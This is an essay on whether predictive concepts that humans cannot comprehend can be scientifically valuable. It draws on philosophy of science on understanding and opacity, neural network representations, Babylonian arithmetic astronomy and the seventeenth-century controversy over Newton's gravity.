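# Whether predictive concepts that humans cannot comprehend can still be scientifically valuable

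## Prediction, understanding and opacity

Scientists have often relied on rules that made good predictions before anyone could explain them. More recently, they have also relied on neural networks, computer programs that engineers fit to large collections of examples, which can predict from patterns that nobody has named. Whether such patterns have scientific value when people cannot comprehend them depends a good deal on what "prediction", "understanding" and "cannot comprehend" mean.

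Suppose a rule combines twenty measurements from a blood sample into a single number. Patients whose number is above 7 always develop a certain disease within the year, and those whose number is below 7 stay well. The rule has never failed, but nobody can say what the number measures, which raises the question of whether the rule is science.

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific if it makes specific predictions that could turn out false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) sets out this test in detail. The blood rule makes such a prediction for every patient, so it seems to pass Popper's test. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) imagined an oracle that correctly forecasts every particle physics experiment and every chemical reaction. They wrote that such an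 oracle would transform technology, but that scientists would still want to know how it arrived at its forecasts.

### The basic terms

A prediction is a statement about cases that were not used to build the rule behind it, whether or not anyone has already observed them. Astronomers knew of an oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein published general relativity, but many philosophers accept it as a prediction of the theory because Einstein did not use it to construct the theory. The opposite of prediction is accommodation, which means fitting a rule to data already in hand. Accommodation can still support a hypothesis, although it has a poor reputation because people can adjust a hypothesis to fit almost anything. In an example from the philosopher Colin Howson, someone draws a great many tickets from an urn of black and white ones and finds that 30 per cent are black. That person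 has good reason to think that roughly 30 per cent of all the tickets are black, even though the hypothesis comes straight from the data.

An explanation is an account of why something happens, such as a cause, a mechanism or a law from which it follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) illustrates Carl Hempel's version with a rusting metal bar. We explain the rust by deducing it from the moisture in the air, the bar's composition and a law that connects the two with rusting. Other philosophers, including Wesley Salmon, think that an explanation has to identify causal relations in the world, and that a deduction can at best represent them.

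Understanding is a grasp of how the parts of an account fit together, and people show it by applying the account to new questions. Knowing all the facts is not enough. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) describes an imaginary super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked every calculation in an enormous computer simulation. Susan may know that a variable rose above 1 at some step and still not see which earlier values made it do so. Nor can Susan necessarily say what would have happened if one calculation had gone wrong. A feeling of understanding is not enough either. Hempel distrusted the notion of understanding because bad explanations can satisfy people, as conspiracy theories do. Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science at Radboud University, replied that the feeling is distinct from understanding itself and that people can have either one without the other.

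A concept is a reusable way of sorting or measuring things that people can combine with other concepts and apply to new cases. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, uses the example of a metro. The concept applies to the systems in both Munich and London, and one can define a metro line by its stops and the stops by their locations. Having a concept also means being able to do something with it, as when a child who has learned addition solves new sums. A feature is a measurable pattern in data that a model uses to predict, and it need not match any human concept. The number in the blood rule is a feature. It sorts patients, but it is at most partly a concept until someone can combine it with other medical concepts.

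### When a theory is intelligible

De Regt is best known for a test of whether scientists grasp a theory in the way that understanding requires. De Regt and Dieks (2003) introduced it as a general criterion in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026) restates the current wording, in which a theory T is intelligible for scientists in a given context if they "can recognize qualitatively characteristic consequences of T without performing exact calculations". For example, anyone who pictures a gas as molecules striking the walls of a container can see without arithmetic that squeezing the gas into a smaller space will raise its pressure.

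The criterion matters because scientists cannot explain a particular event with a theory alone. They also have to build a model of the event, which means choosing which details to leave out and which approximations to accept. The theory does not determine those choices, and De Regt argues that only someone with a feel for the theory's consequences can make them well. On his account, a phenomenon is understood when scientists have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and does not contradict itself.

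Intelligibility in this sense depends on people and their training, so a theory can become intelligible without changing. Passing the test is sufficient but not necessary for intelligibility, and de Regt and colleagues expect fields with fewer equations than physics to need other tests. An intelligible theory can also be false. The reviewer of de Regt's 2017 book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* worried that a just-so story could meet all the conditions for understanding, particularly because de Regt treats fit with the evidence as a value that scientists may weigh differently rather than as a strict requirement. The worry is fair, and it is also possible for a correct rule to be impossible to think with. The blood rule is an example, because doctors can learn its result for a new patient only by calculating the number.

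### When a process is opaque

Intelligibility is a property of theories, but Paul Humphreys, a philosopher at the University of Virginia, was concerned with processes, above all the chain of calculations in a computer simulation. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". A weather simulation is opaque to a forecaster who reads its output but cannot follow the calculations behind it. Bookbinding is also opaque in this sense to most people who own books, even though they could learn it. Humphreys therefore added a stronger notion, *essential* opacity, which applies when a person's own nature makes it impossible for them to know all the relevant elements.

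Humphreys put most computational science in this stronger class because the calculations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce in practice. But he also conceded that if mathematicians found an exact solution to a simulation's equations, the link between the model and its application would no longer be opaque. So although people cannot follow the simulation's calculations, they might still be able to comprehend the answer another way.

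Critics have questioned the phrase "epistemically relevant". Beisbart pointed out that if the elements are large, such as the state of the simulated weather at each hour, scientists can often know them, and if they are as small as single additions, it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek revised the definition to call a process opaque when nobody can check all its steps by hand. But Susan has checked all the steps and still lacks understanding, so Beisbart proposed a broader definition, on which a method is opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and understand why it produces its results.

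### Four conditions that opacity can hide

Beisbart's definition is closer to ordinary usage, but it covers cases that have little in common. At least four need separating.

A rule is unexplained if people grasp it fully but nobody knows why it works. For example, a family may know that their back door locks only if they lift the handle first. They could teach a guest this rule in seconds, even though none of them knows what is wrong with the door.

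Something is opaque through size if a person can follow each of its steps but there are too many to survey. A supermarket's till receipts for a year are opaque in this way, because a clerk can check any line but cannot take in the whole.

Opacity through unfamiliarity occurs when people lack concepts that they could acquire. Freiesleben observes that nobody had the concept of a smartphone a hundred years ago, but every child learns it today. Concepts can also drop out of use. Freiesleben suggests that people 100,000 years ago probably had rich ideas about hunting that nobody now understands.

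Something is opaque in principle if no human could understand it, even with unlimited time, teaching and tools. A dog, for comparison, can learn that the sound of keys means a walk, but no amount of training will teach it what a mortgage is. Philosophers disagree about whether there is anything that humans are similarly unable to understand.

The blood rule could fall under any of these descriptions. If the number is a weighted sum that a nurse can work out from a printed card, the rule is merely unexplained. If the number takes ten million multiplications, the rule is opaque through size, and a faster computer will not make the calculation any easier to survey. If the twenty measurements together track some bodily process that medicine has not yet identified, the number is opaque through unfamiliarity, and a good textbook might one day make it understandable. These conditions can also occur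 together. Unfamiliarity and opacity in principle are the hardest to tell apart, because in both cases clever people try to understand and fail. Repeated failure therefore cannot establish opacity in principle, although a single success would rule it out.

People also call a system a "black box" when its workings are secret, even if they could be understood once disclosed. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) mentions COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Outsiders cannot inspect COMPAS because it is proprietary, but its documentation suggests that the model is simple enough to follow. A court could remove this kind of opacity by ordering the model's disclosure.

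### What a concept can be worth

Predictive concepts are most obviously useful for forecasting and control. Forecasting requires only a reliable rule, and people can often test its reliability without understanding how it works. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers may trust an opaque method provided that other methods independently check its results. Control also requires knowing whether changing what the rule measures would change the outcome. Freiesleben notes that neural networks use a thing's effects, and accidental correlations with it, as readily as its causes. A drug that lowered a blood measurement used to predict a disease might therefore do nothing for the disease itself.

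A successful prediction can also be evidence. In the nineteenth century William Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by luck, and John Stuart Mill replied that only the ignorant are much impressed by such predictions. A thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher supports Whewell. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, recites the results and guesses that the next will be heads. Another announces all 100 results in advance, ending with heads, and the first 99 come out as announced. Most people would trust the second forecaster about the last toss. Maher argues that the run of successes is strong evidence of a reliable method, even if nobody knows what the method is. In the same way, a doctor can have evidence that the blood rule is reliable without knowing why it works. The rule can still count against a theory. If the accepted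 theory is that the disease strikes at random, the rule refutes it.

Computer results can also provide leads for new research. Krenn and colleagues describe a computer search for the crystal structures that ammonia forms under high pressure. The search found alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄, rather than the dense arrangement of ordinary ammonia molecules (NH₃) that one might have expected. It was the researchers who recognised this as spontaneous ionisation, a process familiar from acid–base chemistry. It has since become a general principle that scientists can apply to matter under high pressure without running a simulation.

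Of the kinds of value a concept can have, opacity most directly threatens explanation. Krenn and colleagues imagine discovering the best possible material for storing energy. It would revolutionise batteries, but it would add nothing to understanding unless chemists could apply the principles behind it in other settings. A concept may therefore have great value in one respect and none in another, and the balance can change as people learn more about it.

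### How neural networks come to have unlabelled insides

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers x₁ to xₙ from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products, usually with a constant, and applies a fixed function σ to the total. Without the constant, its output is σ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ). Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe the usual training procedure. Researchers give the network examples with known answers, such as photographs of animals with the animals' names, and a loss function measures how far its outputs are from those answers. An algorithm, generally some form of gradient descent, repeatedly shifts the weights in the direction that reduces the loss. The researchers then test the network on examples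 they kept out of the training, so its answers there are predictions in the strict sense. The numbers that the network computes between input and output are its internal representations. People supply labels only for the final answers, and nothing in the procedure compares the internal representations with any word or idea, so they take whatever values reduce the error. For example, a network that was supposed to tell huskies from wolves relied on snow in the background.

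Each step inside such a network is simple arithmetic, but there are too many steps for a person to follow. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) argues that neither the users nor the engineers of today's large language models, the networks behind chatbots, can survey the steps to an output in real time. Whether people can follow the calculation is a separate question from what its internal numbers track, which may be something as ordinary as snow or something for which people have no concept yet. Freiesleben proposes that part of a network represents a concept if it becomes active when the concept applies, and if removing or altering it removes or changes the concept's role in the network's predictions. By this standard, Freiesleben finds only weak evidence that single units represent single human concepts. A concept may be spread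 across many units, in which case no single unit can be labelled with it.

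## Babylonian tables that predicted the sky without a model of it

In the last five centuries BC, astronomers in Babylon and Uruk, in what is now southern Iraq, used arithmetic to calculate the dates of eclipses, new moons and planetary appearances well in advance. Historians have found no geometrical or physical model behind their tables. Rochberg (2024), in *Astronomy, Ṭupšarrūtu, and Knowledge in the Cuneiform World*, recounts how the Jesuit mathematician Josef Epping and the Assyriologist J. N. Strassmaier worked out in the 1880s that certain clay tablets full of numbers were tables for the Moon and planets. At the time, most European scholars believed that science had begun with the Greeks.

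### The eclipse cycle of 223 months

A lunar eclipse can happen only at full moon, when the Earth is between the Sun and the Moon. Most full moons pass without one because the Moon's path is tilted relative to the Sun's, so the Moon usually passes above or below the Earth's shadow. For an eclipse, the full Moon must be near one of the two points where the paths cross.

Babylonian astronomers forecast eclipses with a cycle of 223 lunar months, or about 18 years and 11 days, which historians call the Saros. The cycle works because three periods nearly coincide, as Steele sets out in *Geminos and Babylonian astronomy*. While the Moon goes through its phases 223 times, it returns to the same point where its path crosses the Sun's almost exactly 242 times, and to its greatest speed almost exactly 239 times. An eclipse is therefore followed 223 months later by a similar one. A scribe with good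 records of one cycle could copy its pattern into the next without knowing about the coincidence.

The records mattered because the pattern is uneven. According to *The explanation of eclipses in Greco-Roman antiquity* (2013), each cycle contains 38 occasions on which an eclipse is possible. Of the gaps between them, 33 last six months and 5 last five months, for a total of 223 months. Someone who always counted six months ahead would soon be wrong. The cycle also lasts about 6,585⅓ days, and the extra third of a day makes the matching eclipse in the next cycle come about eight hours later by the clock, when the Moon may be below the horizon in Babylon. Tripling the cycle to 669 months, or 19,756 days, removes the fraction. Greek astronomers called this tripled cycle the Exeligmos.

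### A zigzag worked through

The Babylonians wrote numbers in base 60, which we still use for minutes and seconds. Historians transcribe these numbers with a semicolon after the whole part and commas between the places that follow. For example, 11;6,35 means 11 + 6/60 + 35/3600, or about 11.11, and 0;18 means 18/60, or 0.3.

The Moon moves against the stars at a varying speed. One Babylonian table gives its daily motion in degrees, with a maximum of 15;14,35, a minimum of 11;6,35 and a change of 0;18 from one day to the next. Historians call this a zigzag function, because on a graph the values would fall and rise in straight lines. If the motion is at its maximum on day 0, the values are as follows.

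| Day | Moon's motion that day (degrees) | How the scribe gets it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15;14,35 | the maximum |
| 1 | 14;56,35 | subtract 0;18 |
| 2 | 14;38,35 | subtract 0;18 |
| 13 | 11;20,35 | after thirteen subtractions |
| 14 | 11;10,35 | turn at the minimum |
| 15 | 11;28,35 | add 0;18 |
| 27 | 15;4,35 | after thirteen additions |
| 28 | 15;6,35 | turn at the maximum |

A separate rule applies when the values change direction. On day 14 another subtraction would give 11;2,35, which is 0;4 below the minimum, so the scribe instead writes a value 0;4 above the minimum and starts adding. The scribe then predicts the Moon's position by adding each day's motion to the previous day's position.

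The three given numbers determine the length of the cycle. The highest and lowest values differ by 15;14,35 − 11;6,35 = 4;8 degrees. Going down and back up covers twice that, or 8;16, which at 0;18 a day takes 8;16 ÷ 0;18 = 27;33,20 days, or about 27.56. The modern figure for the Moon's return to its greatest speed is less than two minutes shorter. Nine cycles make exactly 248 days, after which the values repeat, so a scribe could reuse the same 248 lines.

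The Moon speeds up and slows down smoothly. The straight lines and sharp turns come from the arithmetic, and nothing suggests that the astronomers believed the Moon's speed actually changed that way.

### What the tables left out

The astronomers had two main ways of handling irregular motion, which historians call System A and System B. Rochberg (2018), in *Reasoning, Representing, and Modeling in Babylonian Astronomy*, explains how each applied to a planet. The tables listed successive events of one kind, such as a planet's first appearance after a period of invisibility. System A divided the zodiac, the band of sky through which the planets travel, into zones, and the distance from one event to the next depended on the zone. System B made that distance rise and fall in a zigzag, so it depended only on the event's place in the table. Neither was meant to describe a moving body. The astronomers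 either had no interest in where the planet was between two events or interpolated its position. Rochberg adds that even the graphs historians draw of these functions are a modern convenience.

Steele notes that no known cuneiform text discusses how the scribes arrived at their functions, so historians have had to reconstruct it. *Analyzing shell structure from Babylonian and modern times* reports one attempt, for the column of the lunar tables that scholars label Φ. The researchers used a computer to calculate when the Sun and Moon rose and set in Babylonian times, then worked out four intervals between these events that Babylonian observers timed around each full moon. No single interval reveals the period of Φ, but the sum of all four rises and falls in step with Φ. The researchers concluded that the column came from adding these observations. If they are right, Babylonian astronomers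 found a useful quantity that nobody could have noticed by looking at the Moon on a single night.

### Toulmin's contrast with the Greeks

The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin made the Babylonians famous among philosophers of science. In *Foresight and Understanding* (1961) he contrasted them with the Ionian Greeks, who lived on the Aegean coast of what is now Turkey and began speculating about the causes of things in the sixth century BC. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), which retells the contrast, mentions the Greek idea that the stars are fire seen through small holes in circular tubes. The Ionians could forecast very little with such ideas, whereas the Babylonians forecast a great deal without offering causes. Toulmin concluded that science aims above all to make nature intelligible, and that people can forecast things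 without understanding them. He rejected the view that science aims at prediction, which would make the Babylonians the better scientists and the Ionians hardly scientists at all.

Toulmin and June Goodfield argued similarly in *The Fabric of the Heavens*, in a passage quoted on the science blogging site Science 2.0. Babylonian methods made eclipses "predictable, but it made them no more intelligible than before", and people remained free to think of the planets however they liked. This seems right about the zigzag, which gives the Moon's motion on every day of the month and would fit equally well if the Moon were a god or a rock.

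*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning* adds that a model can suggest experiments. In the third century BC, Eratosthenes worked out the size of the Earth by comparing the angle of the noon Sun in two Egyptian cities. The comparison makes sense only to someone who pictures sunlight falling on a round Earth, and according to the paper, it probably would not have occurred to a "Babylonian curve-fitter". The paper is mainly a criticism of machine learning that fits data without a model of causes. The example shows how a model can help, but it is weaker evidence for the value of wild speculation, because Eratosthenes relied on geometry and had a much better idea of the Earth's shape than people did when the tubes of fire were proposed some three centuries earlier.

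### Objections from historians

Many historians think that this contrast underrates the Babylonians. In *The place of theory in Babylonian astral science*, Steele (2025) reports that specialists uniformly regard Babylonian astronomy as science, while some non-specialists still hold that only the Greeks invented science. Much of the disagreement is about whether the Babylonians had theories or merely fitted numbers to data.

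There is a good case that the Babylonian astronomers did more than fit numbers. *Studies in Babylonian Lunar Theory* describes a "unified and comprehensive lunar theory" that combined several components, including the uneven motions of the Sun and Moon, the changing length of daylight and the drift of the points where the Moon's path crosses the Sun's. From these the astronomers calculated the times of new and full moons, the size and direction of eclipses, and when the Moon would be visible. People who can combine quantities in this way and apply them to new cases have concepts, whether or not they can say what causes the motions. The Babylonians also did not always follow the data closely. An early scheme made the longest day twice as long as the shortest, and Rochberg notes that other scholars attribute this ratio more to a liking for symmetry or simple numbers than to observation. Later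 astronomers replaced it with a more accurate ratio of 3:2.

Rochberg also objects to using the Greek universe of nested spheres as the standard of comparison. It too was a cultural construction and, in Rochberg's view, represented reality no better than the Babylonian tables did. Rochberg therefore places the Babylonians' work "on a continuum with Ptolemy, Copernicus, Kepler, and Newton". *Beyond Obsolescence*, a paper for a 2026 conference of historians of science, criticises twentieth-century philosophers for excluding Mesopotamia because it supposedly lacked proofs and theoretical treatises. It also disputes that a science must advance by discarding old methods, since Babylonian scholars kept using older kinds of sky lore alongside the new calculations.

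These objections count against the claim that the Babylonians had no theory, but not against Toulmin's point about explanation. Rochberg agrees that the schemes reflect no interest in physical explanation, but argues that science does not require it. Some evidence suggests that this lack of interest held back theoretical progress. Jones, in *The Adaptation of Babylonian Methods in Greek Numerical Astronomy*, finds little sign of important theoretical advances after the schemes reached their standard form. Once the forecasts were at least as accurate as the observations, the astronomers had little reason to investigate further.

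### How Greek astronomers reused the numbers

According to Jones, the Greeks before the second century BC saw no scientific interest in predicting the date of a particular eclipse or appearance of Venus. That began to change with Hipparchus, who was active from about 150 to 125 BC. He is the first Greek astronomer known to have worked extensively with numbers in geometrical models, and he took the most basic of those numbers from Babylon.

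In 1900 the Jesuit scholar F. X. Kugler showed that Hipparchus's lunar periods were Babylonian by comparing them with the newly deciphered tablets. Hipparchus's average month, from one new moon to the next, was 29;31,50,8,20 days, the same as in System B and within a second of the modern value. He also took over the ratios between this month and the Moon's other two periods. In his models the Moon moved on a combination of circles, and the Babylonian periods, which had only been steps in a calculation, set how fast the circles turned.

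Hipparchus also used Babylonian arithmetic to build his geometrical model of the Moon's motion. To measure the relative sizes of the model's circles, he needed the Moon's position at three eclipses. He had to calculate these positions because the Moon's apparent place depends on where on Earth the observer stands. Jones reports that historians have only recently realised that he did so with Babylonian schemes. The geometrical model therefore depended partly on arithmetic that was not based on a model. Hipparchus and later Ptolemy, whose *Almagest* dominated astronomy for centuries, also drew on Babylonian eclipse reports going back to 747 BC.

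Some Greek writers tried to supply the missing reasons. Geminos, who wrote an introduction to astronomy in the first century BC, derived the zigzag for the Moon's speed from the Exeligmos, a period of 19,756 days in which the Moon goes round the zodiac 723 times and 32 degrees further. Dividing that distance by the number of days gives an average of 13;10,35 degrees a day, exactly halfway between the zigzag's maximum and minimum. Steele considers this a justification after the fact and almost certainly not the route the Babylonians took. Steele also says that Hipparchus only pretended to derive the length of the month from observation. Schiefsky, in *Second-Order Knowledge in Ancient Greek Science*, suggests that imported methods like these helped to provoke Greek theorising, because practitioners usually passed on a method without explaining how it had been found, which left the Greeks with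 striking results to explain.

Other people used the tables with little change. A second-century AD papyrus from Roman Egypt is in effect a page of a System B lunar table in Greek numerals. Jones thinks astrologers kept this tradition going alongside the geometrical astronomy of Hipparchus and Ptolemy.

### A clear rule without an explanation

The zigzag was unexplained, but it does not meet any of the other three conditions. It was not opaque through size, because each line takes one addition or subtraction and a few sentences can describe the whole pattern. Scribes wrote down instructions for such calculations, and *New Fragments of Babylonian Astronomical Procedure Texts* (Ossendrijver, 2024) publishes nine more fragments of them, covering Mercury, Saturn and the Moon. The zigzag was not opaque through unfamiliarity for long either. Steele thinks a Greek astronomer could probably have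 learned to read the technical tablets after fairly brief instruction from a Babylonian colleague.

Outsiders faced another barrier because Babylonian scholars regarded their astronomical tables as divine wisdom and a secret of the great gods. This secrecy, like the secrecy around COMPAS, did not make the method itself harder to follow.

The zigzag comes close to passing de Regt's test of intelligibility. Anyone who knows the rule can see without calculating that the Moon will be slowest about two weeks after it is fastest, so a rule can evidently be easy to reason with even if it explains nothing. The blood rule doesn't allow this kind of inference.

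The gaps in astronomers' understanding also changed over time. The astronomers who built the schemes presumably knew which observations they had used, and lacked only an explanation for the Moon's behavior. Jones thinks that by the time the Greeks learned the methods, the Babylonians using them probably knew little or nothing about where the schemes had come from. Hipparchus then used circles to give a geometrical account of the Moon's changing speed. The physical cause remained unexplained until Newton's theory of gravity, about two thousand years after the Babylonians began predicting the effect.

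## Newton's gravity and the charge that it was unintelligible

Isaac Newton published his theory of gravity in 1687, in the *Principia*. In modern notation, any two particles of matter attract each other with a force

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance therefore cuts the force to a quarter. As Descartes Agonistes' *How Facts & Problems Evolve when Natural Philosophies Change* (2020) points out, this means that the atoms in the middle of a distant star are pulling on the atoms in your body, with nothing in between to transmit the pull. Some of Newton's ablest readers accepted his mathematics and still thought that this idea made no sense.

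### Why attraction offended the mechanical philosophers

Many leading natural philosophers in Newton's time believed that matter had only size, shape and motion, and that one body could move another only by touching it. This view, the mechanical philosophy, had replaced the "occult qualities" of the medieval schools, which were hidden powers used to explain the effects of things, such as a sleep-inducing power in opium. René Descartes held that vortices, or whirlpools of fine matter, carried the planets around the Sun. To mechanical philosophers, Newton's attraction across empty space looked like a return to hidden powers.

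The Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens published a mechanical explanation of weight in 1690, in a treatise reprinted in *Oeuvres complètes. Tome XXI. Cosmologie* (1944). He illustrated it by filling a shallow cylinder with water and crushed sealing wax and spinning it on a turntable. The wax first collected around the edge. When Huygens stopped the table, the water kept turning, but the wax had been slowed by rubbing against the bottom and rushed into a heap at the centre. He proposed that a very fine fluid circles the Earth rapidly in every direction, and that bodies have weight because this fluid, which tends to move outwards, pushes slower bodies inwards.

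Huygens could not accept that all particles attract one another, because he thought no principle of mechanics could explain it. In a letter of November 1690, printed in *Oeuvres complètes. Tome IX. Correspondance 1685-1690* (1901), he called the principle of attraction absurd and wondered why Newton had made so many difficult calculations with only that principle to support them.

The letter was to the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who had told Huygens earlier that year that Newton seemed to treat gravity as an incorporeal and inexplicable power. Leibniz developed the charge in 1716 in a written dispute with Newton's ally Samuel Clarke, published by the Newton Project. If the Sun attracts the Earth through empty space, Leibniz argued, then either God moves the Earth directly, which would be a perpetual miracle, or the attraction is "a Chimerical Thing, a Scholastick occult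 Quality". Clarke had argued that attraction was natural because it was regular, but Leibniz replied that something is natural only if the natures of created things can explain it.

Leibniz also complained that Newton's law did not explain why all the known planets go around the Sun in the same direction and in nearly the same plane, as the moons of Jupiter and Saturn do around their planets. The law would allow them to go in either direction, whereas a vortex would carry them all along together. Newton attributed the arrangement to an intelligent creator, but Leibniz thought it unphilosophical to appeal to God when a physical cause was available. Astronomers now think that the planets formed from a single rotating disc of gas and dust, so Leibniz was right to look for a physical cause, although he was wrong to choose a vortex.

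### Newton's answer

Newton told the clergyman Richard Bentley in a 1693 letter that he did not believe lifeless matter could act across empty space by its own nature. Ducheyne, in *Understanding (in) Newton's Argument for Universal Gravitation*, argues that Newton objected to matter moving itself rather than to action at a distance as such. When Newton later suggested that an ether might cause gravity, he described its particles as repelling one another without touching.

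Newton answered the charge publicly in the General Scholium, an essay he added to the second edition of the *Principia* in 1713. He first attacked the theory that vortices carry the planets around the Sun. A line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so the planet moves faster when it is nearer the Sun. For a vortex to produce this motion, the orbital periods of its parts would have to increase with the square of their distance from the Sun. But the planets' orbital periods increase with the 3/2 power of distance, and a single vortex could not follow both rules. Comets also cut across the planets' paths more freely than any vortex would permit.

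Newton wrote that the cause of gravity acts on all the matter in a body, right to the centre, whereas mechanical causes usually act on surfaces. He had been unable to discover this cause from the phenomena, and he added, "I frame no hypotheses" (in the 1729 translation; other translators prefer "feign" to "frame"). For Newton it was enough that gravity exists, follows the laws he had stated and accounts for the motions of the planets and the tides.

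He defended this position further in a letter of 1712 that Ducheyne discusses, arguing that a person can understand how the wheels of a clock drive one another without knowing why the weight that powers them is heavy. If explaining something also required knowing the cause of its cause, nobody could explain anything without tracing it back to the beginning of the world. This is a good reply, and it shows how his theory differed from the Babylonian tables. Newton explained why the Moon's speed changes by the pull of the Earth and the Sun, and left only the pull unexplained, while the Babylonian zigzag gave the speed without any reason for it to change.

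The mechanical philosophers also relied on unexplained assumptions. *Gravity, Occult Qualities, and Newton's Ontology of Powers* examines Newton's claim that gravity is no more mysterious than inertia or the fact that two bodies cannot occupy the same place. Voltaire similarly told French readers in *Letters on the English or Lettres Philosophiques* that they understood pushing no better than pulling. The argument works well against Huygens, who simply assumed that the particles of his fluid were perfectly hard.

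### The Moon test and other predictions

Newton's best-known check on the law compares the Moon with a falling stone. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the centre of the Earth as we are. If gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon should accelerate towards the Earth at 1/60², or 1/3600, of the stone's rate. The stone accelerates at 9.81 m/s², so the Moon should accelerate at 9.81 ÷ 3600 = 0.00273 m/s².

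The Moon's orbit provides a separate figure. A body moving in a circle of radius r with period T accelerates towards the centre at 4π²r/T². The Moon's orbital radius is about sixty Earth radii, or 382,000,000 metres, and its period is 27 days, 7 hours and 43 minutes, or 2,360,580 seconds. Its acceleration is therefore 39.48 × 382,000,000 ÷ 2,360,580², or about 0.00271 m/s². This differs by less than 1 per cent from the figure derived from falling objects on Earth.

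Newton calculated that the Moon, if it lost its sideways motion, would fall 15.093 Paris feet (each about 32.5 centimetres) in its first minute. Because a falling body covers 3,600 times as far in a minute as in a second, a stone at the Earth's surface should fall the same distance in one second. Huygens had used pendulums to measure this distance as 15.096 feet. The match is suspiciously good. Ducheyne notes that astronomers' estimates of the Moon's distance ranged from 56½ to 62½ Earth radii, and that Newton chose the convenient value of 60 and applied a correction for the Sun's pull. Without the correction, 60 radii gives 15.009 feet. But the agreement does not depend on these choices, because Huygens's measurement lies within the range that the estimates allow.

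The shape of the Earth provided a harder test. Huygens calculated that the Earth's rotation should make its diameter at the equator 1 part in 578 longer than its axis, while Newton, who added up the attractions of all the Earth's particles, got 1 part in 231. The two theories disagreed about how much more slowly a pendulum clock would run near the equator. Early evidence favoured Huygens. When he used his figures to correct the clocks on a Dutch ship returning from the Cape of Good Hope, its recorded route fitted the map much better. Ducheyne reports that measurements settled the question in favour of universal gravitation only in the eighteenth century.

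Astronomers then used Newton's theory to predict things that nobody had yet seen. The English astronomer Edmond Halley concluded that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same object and predicted its return around the end of 1758. The French mathematician Alexis Clairaut and two colleagues calculated how much Jupiter and Saturn would delay it, and expected it to pass closest to the Sun in mid-April 1759. It did so on 13 March. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used small irregularities in the motion of Uranus to work out where an unknown planet must be, and Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position on his first night of searching.

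### From an absurdity to a model for physics

By then few physicists were still troubled by the lack of a mechanism. According to Merz (1906), the view of Roger Cotes, who edited the second edition of the *Principia*, spread through Europe. Cotes regarded gravity as a property of matter as basic as extension, which Newton had expressly declined to say. Some always dissented, including the mathematician Leonhard Euler. In the 1690s the Swiss mathematician Nicolas Fatio de Duillier had claimed, in a letter in Huygens's *Oeuvres complètes. Tome X. Correspondance 1691-1695* (1905), that he had a mechanical cause from which the inverse-square law followed. But according to Merz, the idea of explaining attraction by motion got no serious attention until well into the nineteenth century.

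Physicists also began to model other theories on gravity. In the *Opticks*, Newton had suggested that small particles might attract one another over short distances, since gravity, magnetism and electricity already showed that nature worked in this way. Merz notes that Pierre-Simon Laplace quoted the passage in his theory of why liquids rise in narrow tubes. In 1785 Charles-Augustin de Coulomb established an inverse-square law for electric charges. In 1847 the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz wrote that nature would be completely comprehensible only once physicists had traced everything in it to attractions and repulsions that depend on distance. Attraction, which Huygens had called absurd, had become a standard for understanding nature.

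The standard of intelligibility soon changed again. Michael Faraday pictured the space around a magnet as full of lines of force, and in the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell turned this picture into a theory of electric and magnetic fields. A field has a value at every point in space, and a change at one point spreads through neighbouring points at the speed of light. Lord Kelvin returned to something like Huygens's view, holding that the test of understanding in physics was whether one could build a mechanical model.

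Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity removed action at a distance from gravity in 1915. In this theory, mass curves space and time, and a planet follows the straightest path available through them. If the Sun suddenly moved, the Earth would continue on its old course for about eight minutes, whereas under Newton's formula it would respond at once. The theory also accounted for a slow drift in Mercury's orbit, 43 seconds of arc per century, which Le Verrier had tried to explain by proposing another undiscovered planet.

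### Whether physicists understood gravity or got used to it

De Regt and Dieks hold that intelligibility depends on context. The history of gravitation, the subject of a chapter in de Regt's *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, illustrates this view. On their account, physicists after Newton acquired new skills and background beliefs and became able to reason with the concept of attraction.

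In *The Motion-Body Problem*, the philosopher Colin McGinn treats action at a distance as something people accepted even though it was unintelligible, and suggests that Newton and his followers would gladly have got rid of it if they could. The history gives this view some support. Nobody between Newton and Helmholtz discovered how one mass pulls another, and people stopped asking, mainly because the law worked so well.

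Huygens is an awkward case for de Regt's criterion. By 1690 he could see the typical consequences of Newton's theory and do the exact calculations, even though he found its central principle absurd. He repeated the Moon test in his own way. He knew that the Earth's rotation reduces a body's weight at the equator by 1/289. The Moon's circle is 60 times as large as the equator and takes 27.3 times as long to complete, so the outward tendency there is 60 ÷ 27.3², or about 0.08, times as great. That is about 1/3600 of the body's weight on Earth, which is what is needed to balance a gravity that weakens with the square of the distance. Ducheyne concludes that scientists can understand a theory without sharing its standards of explanation, and that de Regt and Dieks were wrong to make sharing them a condition of understanding.

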